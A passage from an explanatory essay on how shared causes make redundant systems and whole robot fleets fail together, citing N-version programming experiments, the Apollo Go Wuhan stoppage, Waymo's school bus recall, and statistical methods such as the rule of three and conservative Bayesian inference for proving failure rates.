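| 20% | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 2.0 × 10^-4 |

The last column is somewhat pessimistic because the simple model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, while a real shared cause may leave the third working. Still, once a machine has two channels, its designer usually gains more by lowering β than by adding parts.

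The value of β is hard to know. IEC 61508 gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, an article from the safety consultancy exida. To check such values, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They suggested values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. Raising β from 5% to 20% for a pair of fire dampers makes the predicted chance of losing both about four times higher.

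Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment and others had a great many, so a value of β from one site is a poor predictor of the value at another. Hauge and colleagues traced the shared causes to design, to surroundings that corrode or overheat the equipment, and to operation and maintenance. The duplicated parts in a robot are exposed to all of these causes, since they usually come from the same supplier, sit in the same casing and are maintained by the same technician.

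### Programs by different authors

Running two copies of the same program doesn't protect against a mistake in it, because both copies make the same error on the same input. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the machine runs them all and acts on the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, three mediocre ones can be much more reliable together than any one of them alone.

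Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether a simplified missile defense system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. They estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use, if unusual events occur every ten minutes.

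Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. It happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

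The students had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so having had the same teacher cannot explain them.

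Programmers who work in isolation can still write programs that fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 expected if their failures were independent. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a theoretical analysis from 1985 that reached this conclusion in general form. A later refinement showed that failures could coincide less often than if they were independent, as long as different development methods make different inputs hard.

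Testing can leave the remaining faults more alike. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, three teams wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor, all working from the same specification. Mistakes in that specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

Supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the students' faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a later NASA study had used a method close to the one their critics favored and had also found dependent failures. Bishop objects that the missile program may be close to a worst case, because it combines many conditions in a way that hides most internal errors and then exposes them in several programs at once.

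Both sides' evidence shows that diversity still reduces failures. Among the 1986 programs, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for three that voted, a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied a factor of roughly 600. Bishop reports that an average trio in the NASA study reduced the failure rate by a factor of only four compared with a single program, while trios in a later flight-control experiment reduced it by a factor of about 13.

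AI coding agents, which can produce dozens of versions cheaply, have revived interest in the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 different models. Of the 69 programs the agents generated, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs drew the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from rival companies often wrote programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

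Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million by outvoting the unusual mistakes. The worst single program failed 10,469 times. The worst trio failed only 419 times, but so did the trios at the 95th and 99th percentiles, which suggests that at least two programs in each of these trios had the shared mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Five programs voting together raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that voting would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

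A designer therefore cannot claim a failure rate of 10^-9 by multiplying the failure rates of two programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify the multiplication at such low rates. A more modest use of two different programs is to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew can continue safely with backup procedures. This needs only one of the programs to be right, but it also needs a safe state to fall back on, which a walking humanoid lacks.

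### From one machine to a fleet

The 100,000 household robots don't back each other up, so a shared cause need not raise their average number of accidents. It changes how the accidents are distributed. Compare a fleet that has ten separate accidents a year on average with one that has no separate accidents but faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that causes 10,000 at once:

| | Separate accidents | One shared event |
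|---|---|---|
| Average number of accidents a year | 10 | 10 |
| One owner's chance of an accident in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a year without accidents | 1 in 22,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly number | 3 | 316 |
| Chance of more than 30 accidents in a year | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

An individual owner has no reason to prefer one fleet to the other, but the difference matters greatly to an insurer. Premiums that cover 15 claims a year would nearly always be enough for the first fleet, while the insurer of the second would collect premiums for centuries, on average, and then face 10,000 claims in a week. Hospitals and repair crews have the same problem, because they can prepare for ten accidents spread across a country over a year but not for thousands in a morning. Whether society should also care more about one large accident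 than about many small ones is a separate question of values.

A shared fault causes a mass failure only if its trigger reaches many robots at about the same time. Suppose every robot has the same mistake in its software, but the trigger is a glass door with a dog asleep behind it. The robots will encounter that situation on different days, so the accidents will happen one at a time and look much like random breakdowns.

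Modern robots are connected in ways that can make them fail together. A software update can install a new fault in the whole fleet overnight. A cloud service that many robots rely on can go down. An error in a shared map can affect every vehicle that uses the same road. Older machines had fewer such links. A cracked brake in one elevator did not affect the elevator next door, and two elevators of the same model did not share a server.

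An outside event can also cause many machines to fail together. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped, some in the middle of intersections, and that the company suspended its service. A dark traffic light at one junction is a routine problem, but when hundreds go dark, every car in the area faces the same unusual situation, and the operator's staff may have to help many of them at once.

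### Apollo Go in Wuhan

A larger stoppage occurred a few months later in the central Chinese city of Wuhan, one of the main sites of Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said there were 100 or more such cars.

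Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other drivers running into the backs of stationary robotaxis. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports one passenger's account of being stopped on an elevated ring road during a 20-minute trip that took nearly two hours. He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing so close.

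Neither Baidu nor the authorities have published a detailed cause, and police mentioned only a suspected "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. Some passenger accounts fit this view. An automated message in the car on the ring road gave a "network issue" as the cause. Its passenger said that the car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded, which suggests that the car could still drive. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's return, reports that a customer service agent gave another passenger a similar explanation. On this account, the lost connection triggered a safety routine that stopped each car in place, but this remains unconfirmed.

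If so, each car may have done what its designers intended. Stopping is a reasonable safe state for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping in fast lanes on the same evening are a hazard to all traffic behind them, including ambulances. An analysis of a single car would not reveal this hazard, because it would treat the road around the car as normal.

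The stoppage also overwhelmed the means of recovery. One passenger said that the system had repeatedly cut off emergency calls from the car and that reaching customer service had taken more than 20 attempts, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. Operators usually plan their rescue staff around separate breakdowns. If each of 1,000 cars needs help once in 100 days, the company gets about ten calls a day, which a few crews can handle. If 100 cars need help within minutes, those crews get ten days' worth of calls at once. Remote assistance therefore has a beta factor too, because a fault that stops many cars together can also overload the staff who are supposed to help them.

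The official response affected more companies than Baidu. Apollo Go stopped taking passengers in Wuhan the next day. In April, three national agencies called in officials from cities with driverless vehicles and told local governments to review the vehicles' safety, and China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses, according to people interviewed by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Competitors whose cars had kept running could not expand their fleets either. The review ended in late June and licensing gradually resumed, as The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July.

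By early August, passengers could again call Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan. The service avoided the crowded center, FintecDaily reported in September. The city's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its findings, but FintecDaily found that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the exact cause or what it had changed. Other operators therefore cannot easily check whether their fleets have the same weakness.

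### Waymo and the school buses

A common-cause failure can also unfold slowly. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

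The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened a preliminary investigation in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update that it said it had finished installing by mid-November. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, a formal review of whether the repair was adequate, for 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete.

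The update could have lowered the rate of violations even if most of them happened after it was installed. Almost a year had passed since then, the cars may have driven more miles near schools, and school officials knew what to look for. But the update did not eliminate the violations. One possible reason is that the same violation can have several causes. A car might fail to recognize a stop arm at a certain angle, for example, or wrongly conclude that the bus is about to leave. Fixing one of these faults would leave the other in every car. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

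In Wuhan, one trigger apparently affected at least a hundred cars within a short time. In the school bus cases, separate encounters triggered similar behavior in different cars over many months. An analyst who inspected one of those cars for a fault of its own would have found nothing unusual. The 25 violations, across two cities, required a correction to all the cars, including the great majority that had never passed a school bus illegally.

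### Deliberate attack

An attacker can trigger a software fault on purpose. Suppose the household robots have a fault like the rarest in Littlewood's IBM data, which ordinary use would trigger only about once in 5,000 years of running. Someone who discovers the fault and can reach the robots over a network can trigger it right away in all 100,000 of them. The once-in-5,000-years rate still describes ordinary use, but it doesn't predict the danger from an attack.

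A hundred million uneventful hours of normal operation show that ordinary homes seldom produce a dangerous input, but they contain little information about inputs that a hostile expert has spent months constructing. Redundancy also protects less well against an attacker, who can look for whatever the channels have in common. If one computer can disable both of a robot's stopping channels, the attacker needs to take over only that computer, and the one-in-a-million calculation does not apply.

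Security researchers have shown that such access is possible in practice. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep through its wireless connection, and the manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025, other researchers disclosed a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree that could let one compromised robot take over others nearby. Neither case was an attack on the public, but both show that a fault in one unit can give access to many, which is the condition for the 10,000-accident year.

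Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability per hour of an attack. Attackers choose their moment, learn from failed attempts and react to defenses, so past frequencies may not hold next year. Security engineers therefore tend to ask what an attacker would need, what the attacker could then reach and how quickly the operator would notice. The update system deserves particular attention because it is designed to change the software on every robot. Manufacturers commonly protect it with digital signatures so that robots reject software from anyone else, but someone who steals the signing key can get past that check on every robot at once.

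### One repair for every machine

The same channel also lets manufacturers repair a whole connected fleet quickly, which is a large advantage over older machines. Suppose a software fault causes ten separate accidents a year among the 100,000 robots. On average, the third accident comes after about three and a half months. If the manufacturer then recognizes the pattern and a correct repair reaches every robot a week later, the fault will cause about three accidents in total, instead of 100 over ten years. Random hardware failures can't be prevented this way, because replacing one worn brake doesn't make the other robots' brakes less likely to fail.

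Waymo's update had reached more than 3,000 cars before the company announced the recall. A mechanical recall of the same size would have required each car to visit a workshop. But a wrong repair spreads just as fast as a right one. Shared software therefore makes a fleet safer when a fault first causes a few minor accidents, but increases the danger from faults that cause a disaster the first time they appear.

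Staged rollout keeps much of this advantage while exposing fewer machines to a bad update. The manufacturer installs an update on a small group of machines, watches them, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a bad update makes one robot in ten move violently on its first day. Installing it on all 100,000 robots at once would cause about 10,000 accidents. If the manufacturer started with 100 robots, there would be about ten accidents, and the chance that none of the 100 malfunctions that day is only about 1 in 38,000. Testing the update in an empty hall first could prevent those ten accidents as well.

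Releasing an update to a small group first reveals only faults that occur often and soon. If an update causes one accident per 10,000 robots a year, a trial on 1,000 robots for a week has about a 1 in 500 chance of revealing it. If the trigger is the first snowfall or a particular date, a trial in June will miss it however many robots take part. Staging also delays repairs. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous flaw, or an attack in progress, has to weigh the risk of a hasty update against the continuing harm from robots that haven't yet received it.

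Running different software on different robots can limit how much of a fleet fails together. If a separate team wrote the software for half of the robots, a failure that would have struck the whole fleet might strike only half, although it could now start in either of two programs. The average number of accidents would stay about the same, but the worst case would be smaller. The experiments with separately written programs suggest that some faults would still appear in both halves, and the manufacturer would have to maintain and repair two programs. Most companies would probably find this too expensive for a whole robot.

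Bishop describes an older practice that gets more out of diversity by protecting a system with parts that work on different principles. A nuclear plant can have shutdown rods, borated water and a concrete containment. A robot arm could have a mechanical clutch that slips above a certain force, so that a bad command from any source, including an attacker, cannot make the arm push harder. The clutch can still wear out, but software updates and misunderstandings in the program's specification do not affect it.

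Local fallback addresses the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan. A robot that loses its connection should be able to use its own sensors and computer to reach a safe state that suits its surroundings. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections and active traffic lanes during the San Francisco power cut, so Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lowest acceptable standard. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a mandatory Chinese national standard that drafters completed in June would require a driverless car to control itself safely when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

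Every car runs the same fallback software, so they can all share a fault in it. The software may also work well for one car but badly for a hundred, for instance if they all head for the same stretch of roadside. An operator can look for such problems by disconnecting a group of cars on a closed course to simulate a network failure.

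## How much failure-free operation would prove a machine safe enough?

The most direct way to check a failure rate is to run the machine and count its failures. Confirming a target rate with 95% confidence takes a failure-free test about three times as long as the target's average time between failures, so a target of one failure in ten million hours requires about 30 million hours. That is practical for modest targets, but for the lowest ones it can take longer than any machine stays in service. Engineers can shorten the test by using what they already know about the design, but the conclusion then depends on that knowledge being correct.

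### The rule of three

If a machine has dangerous failures at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for n hours without one is exp(−λn). A long run without failures would be unlikely if λ were high. Testers therefore look for the rate at which a run as clean as theirs would happen only 5% of the time:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free hours is 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes ln(100), or about 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies these figures to the integrity levels of IEC 61508. Showing a rate below 10^-7 per hour takes 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 46 million at 99%. A protection system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, like the one at Sizewell B, needs only 3,000 failure-free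 demands at 95% confidence or 4,600 at 99%.

The 100,000 household robots together run for 100 million hours a year, so they accumulate 30 million hours in about 110 days. If they have no dangerous failure in that time, the manufacturer can claim a rate below 10^-7 per hour. But all the robots would already be in people's homes, and if the true rate were 10^-6, they would have about 30 dangerous failures in that time. Testing before sale would avoid this, but 1,000 robots running day and night in a laboratory would take almost three and a half years to accumulate the same hours.

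The 95% means that if the rate were 10^-7 or higher, at most 5% of such tests would end without a failure. It is not the probability that the rate is below 10^-7, which also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test. The test rejects many machines that meet the target. A robot with one tenth of the permitted rate still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 million hours. A robot needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the target to have a 95% chance of passing.

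A test can still prove a machine safe enough after a failure if it is long enough. The multiplier rises from 3 with no failures to 4.7 with one and 6.3 with two, so a manufacturer that plans a test of 47 million hours can allow one failure. It has to choose the length in advance. If it plans for 30 million hours and extends the test to 47 million only when a failure occurs, a robot with a failure rate of exactly 10^-7 per hour has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance again.

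### Tests that last for centuries

At aviation's target, the arithmetic becomes hopeless. Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of only 10^-9 during a ten-hour mission, which works out at one failure in 10^10 hours. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see the first failure:

| Systems on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
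| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a useful test would take longer still. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at once. Household robots would be cheaper, but even the fleet of 100,000 would need a century to accumulate 10^10 hours.

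There is an exception for systems that rarely have to do anything. To meet the ten-hour target, a flight control program that reads its sensors ten times a second can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10^15. A system that receives one input a month usually receives none in ten hours, so it can fail on 7 inputs in 100 million and still meet the same target. If testers can run an input every tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure depends on how often inputs arrive in real use:

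| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

This helps with an emergency shutdown system, because testers can present it with years' worth of emergencies in an afternoon, but not with a humanoid's balance controller, which works continuously. Butler and Finelli also warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers must check every answer, which may take longer than producing it.

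### Counting on repairs

Testers normally repair a program when it fails, and the failures tend to become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it to estimate how reliable the latest version is. In principle, that lets testers use the whole debugging history instead of starting again after each repair.

Butler and Finelli applied the growth model to data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the improvement continued at the same pace, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the ten-hour target, and at ten inputs a second the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Plain testing would take 1.14 million years,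 so the growth model shortens the test by a factor of between 2 and 25, but a practical test would need a factor of many thousands.

Littlewood explains that debugging brings diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each of them helps less. In one command and control system, engineers reached a mean time to failure of 289 seconds after testing for 22 times that long. To reach 1,054 seconds, they had to test for 70 times 1,054 seconds.

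A more serious objection is that the latest repair may have introduced a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. The earlier history contains no failures from this fault, so the curve continues smoothly past the repair. Littlewood thinks the only good reason for high confidence in a particular repair is that the program has since run for a long time without a failure.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight reliability growth models to 51 months of data from Waymo's test cars, during which human drivers took over 528 times. The models' predictions differed, but after the researchers corrected for past errors, most gave a median distance to the next takeover of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The researchers recommend using such forecasts to plan tests, where a wrong answer does little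 harm, but not to support safety claims.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a record without failures can support in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* (1993). Suppose that an assessor has no prior opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. The probability of another s hours without a failure, after t hours without one, is then the average of exp(−λ(t + s)) over all rates divided by the average of exp(−λt). This comes to

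t / (t + s).

A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. The household robots that have just passed their 30-million-hour test have an even chance of getting through the next 110 days without a dangerous failure, and a 23% chance of getting through a full year. To predict a failure-free period much longer than the one already observed, an assessor needs strong evidence from another source.

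*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study of driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, made the problem famous. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports its figures. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that a car was 20% better would take about 5 billion miles, or more than two centuries for the same hundred cars.

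Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its reported pace of more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed the first of these distances, 275 million miles, in early July. Reaching 5 billion would take more than 20 years at that pace.

This does not mean that Waymo has passed Kalra and Paddock's test, because its total counts all miles, not just those without a death. The cars also drove those miles with many versions of the software, in a handful of cities with little snow, while the human figure is a national average, which Waymo itself advises against using. However, the mileage is more than enough to compare crashes that cause injuries, which are hundreds of times more common than deaths.

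### Starting from a partial belief

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before road testing. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior, and nobody can justify all of those details.

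Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem by requiring only a few beliefs from the assessor. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion. In the main example from Zhao and colleagues, the developers want a car that causes 1.09 × 10^-10 deaths per mile, one hundredth of the rate for human drivers. Before road testing starts, an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this target. The assessor also believes that no car can have a rate below 10^-15 deaths per mile, since a tire or an engine may fail on a highway however good the software is. The assessor has no view on how the remaining 10% of probability is spread among rates above the target.

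The claim to test is that the car is no worse than a human driver, at p = 1.09 × 10^-8. For a test without deaths, the worst prior contains only two rates. It puts the 90% at ε = 1.09 × 10^-10, the highest rate that still meets the developers' goal. It puts the 10% just above p, because a car that barely misses the requirement is the hardest bad car to detect. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car meets the requirement is at least

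0.9 exp(−εn) / (0.9 exp(−εn) + 0.1 exp(−pn)).

An assessor who starts out 90% confident in the car gives it odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Failure-free driving therefore has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who started at 10% confidence would need 476 million miles, and one who started at 50% would need 273 million, almost the same as the rule of three requires.

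Fewer miles are needed only because of the prior. The assessor was already 90% confident before the car went on the road, and the 69 million miles raise that to 95%. No amount of driving can support a claim that the death rate is below ε, because the assessor's prior beliefs give no reason to expect a rate that low.

The 90% therefore needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a separate safety system that monitors the car's neural networks and can bring it to a safe stop. Such a system may be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Assessors could also work out what share of earlier systems that passed the same checks later proved free of dangerous faults. If 18 out of 20 did, that would be some basis for 90%. But "free of dangerous faults" would have to mean about one death per 10 billion miles, and no driverless fleet has driven far enough to show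 that. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues say that how to support strong enough prior beliefs for driverless cars is an unsolved problem.

A "conservative" answer is conservative only relative to the assessor's stated beliefs, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses. It is the worst answer consistent with those beliefs, so it offers no protection if the 90% was too high. The worst prior also depends on what is being measured. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who takes the worst prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, and uses it for another will get an answer that is too optimistic.

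### When a failure does occur

Suppose one person dies during the test. The worst prior then puts the 90% at 10^-15 deaths per mile instead of 1.09 × 10^-10. A death would be extremely unlikely in a car that good, so it is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the car needs about 1.6 billion miles with no second death to reach 95% confidence, more than 20 times the distance needed with no deaths. The ordinary calculation, with its multiplier of 4.7, gives 435 million miles.

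Much of that difference comes from the assessor's choice of 10^-15 as the best any car could do. If the assessor had chosen 10^-12 instead, the distance would fall to about 920 million miles. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which figure is right, so an assessor should report how much the distance changes between them.

How engineers record a failure can also determine whether later successes restore confidence in a machine. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a driverless car's planned move. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it fails once after a long run without failures, and the assessor has assumed only a minimum for the two failure probabilities combined. Enough further successes will restore the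 lost confidence if the log records just "one failure", but no number will if it records which kind of failure occurred. This is because the worst prior can give that kind of failure zero probability in a good monitor.

An assessor with the less detailed log would therefore reach a reassuring conclusion that the complete log does not support. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can recover the confidence by justifying a separate minimum for each kind of failure, which requires evidence about how often good monitors make each mistake.

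### Whether the future resembles the test

All these calculations assume that the machine will face the same mix of situations after the test as during it. Suppose the household robots run for 30 million hours in tidy apartments without a dangerous failure. Later, they spend 1% of their time in homes with glass doors, where they fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours. Those homes alone raise the fleet's average rate to 10^-6 per hour, ten times the upper bound from the test.

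Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future use must have exactly the same distribution of inputs as the test. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records don't contain that combination, because nobody uses maintenance mode in normal operation. If the combination occasionally occurs in a customer's application, the software will fail there despite its excellent record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

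Taken literally, the demand for an identical distribution would rule out almost every real application, because no two years of use are exactly alike. Littlewood's earlier requirement, that test cases be statistically representative of real use, is more workable. But the assessor must still argue, on grounds other than statistics, that the differences between test and use don't matter.

The calculations also treat each hour or mile as an independent trial. That is reasonable for a worn brake but not for a fault that affects the whole fleet at once. If the trigger is a calendar date or a server failure, the relevant exposure is 110 days, not the 30 million hours that the robots ran. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 events in 110 days, or about ten a year. A record that can rule out frequent separate accidents is therefore consistent with several fleet-wide accidents a year.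 Running more robots would not lower this bound, because it depends on the number of days without a failure.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may not be independent. The method still guarantees a conservative answer, but it cannot identify which shared triggers the tests missed.

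Finally, testers must notice every failure. If the robots' logs miss half of all dangerous failures, 30 million hours without a recorded failure support a bound of only 2 × 10^-7 per hour. Some failures are hard to recognize even with complete logs. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, this does not show that braking was necessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the monitor.

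### What an update does to the evidence

New software makes a robot slightly different from the one that was tested. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free operation since the last change. If the household robots receive an update every month, together they run each version for about 8.3 million hours. Even if they never failed, the best bound for any version would be 3.6 × 10^-7 per hour, so the manufacturer could never show a rate as low as 10^-7 under this rule.

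Robotaxis have the same problem. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, a software version that stays in service for two months covers about 35 million miles. If there are no deaths in that distance, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is still roughly eight times the American average for human drivers. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence, to decide whether each software release is ready. It then uses the crash record after release to check that process.

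Updates also make safety records look better than they should. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) that engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the data on that failure obsolete. If a manufacturer replaces every version that fails, the version in service will always have a perfect record, and an assessor who looks only at that version won't learn how often earlier versions failed.

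Throwing away all earlier evidence seems wasteful when an update changes one line of code. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues therefore add another belief to the calculation, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose that the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that it needed. The distance that the new version must then drive without a death depends on that confidence:

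| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The figure for 95% comes from applying the paper's formula. At 95% confidence, the old evidence already no longer helps, because a new car with the original 90% prior would need only 69 million miles. At 80%, relying on the old version is much worse than starting again. This happens because the assessor has replaced a direct belief about the new version with a weaker one about how it compares with the old. An assessor who can justify the direct belief for the new version should use it.

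A manufacturer that wants to keep using evidence from before an update must therefore be almost certain that the update did no harm. If one in 20 of its past updates made the robots more dangerous, it can justify only about 95% confidence that a new one did not. The same formula applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city, except that the company must be confident that the new streets are no harder to drive than the old ones.

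A staged rollout can also build up evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which the safe operation of a small fleet justifies the next, larger step. But a failure along the way may still be likely. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, an assessor with no prior opinions would give robots that have run for 100,000 hours without a failure only a 1 in 300 chance of reaching 30 million hours without one, however many steps the manufacturer takes.

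### Testing one scenario at a time

Most of a robotaxi's miles are uneventful, so developers prefer to test dangerous situations deliberately. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in one of every 10,000 traffic scenarios. If a car handles 30,000 realistic versions of this situation without a collision, the rule of three puts its probability of failing in it below 1 in 10,000. The situation then adds less than 1 in 100 million to the car's overall probability of failure per scenario. The car would need to go through 300 million scenarios in ordinary driving to encounter the situation as many times.

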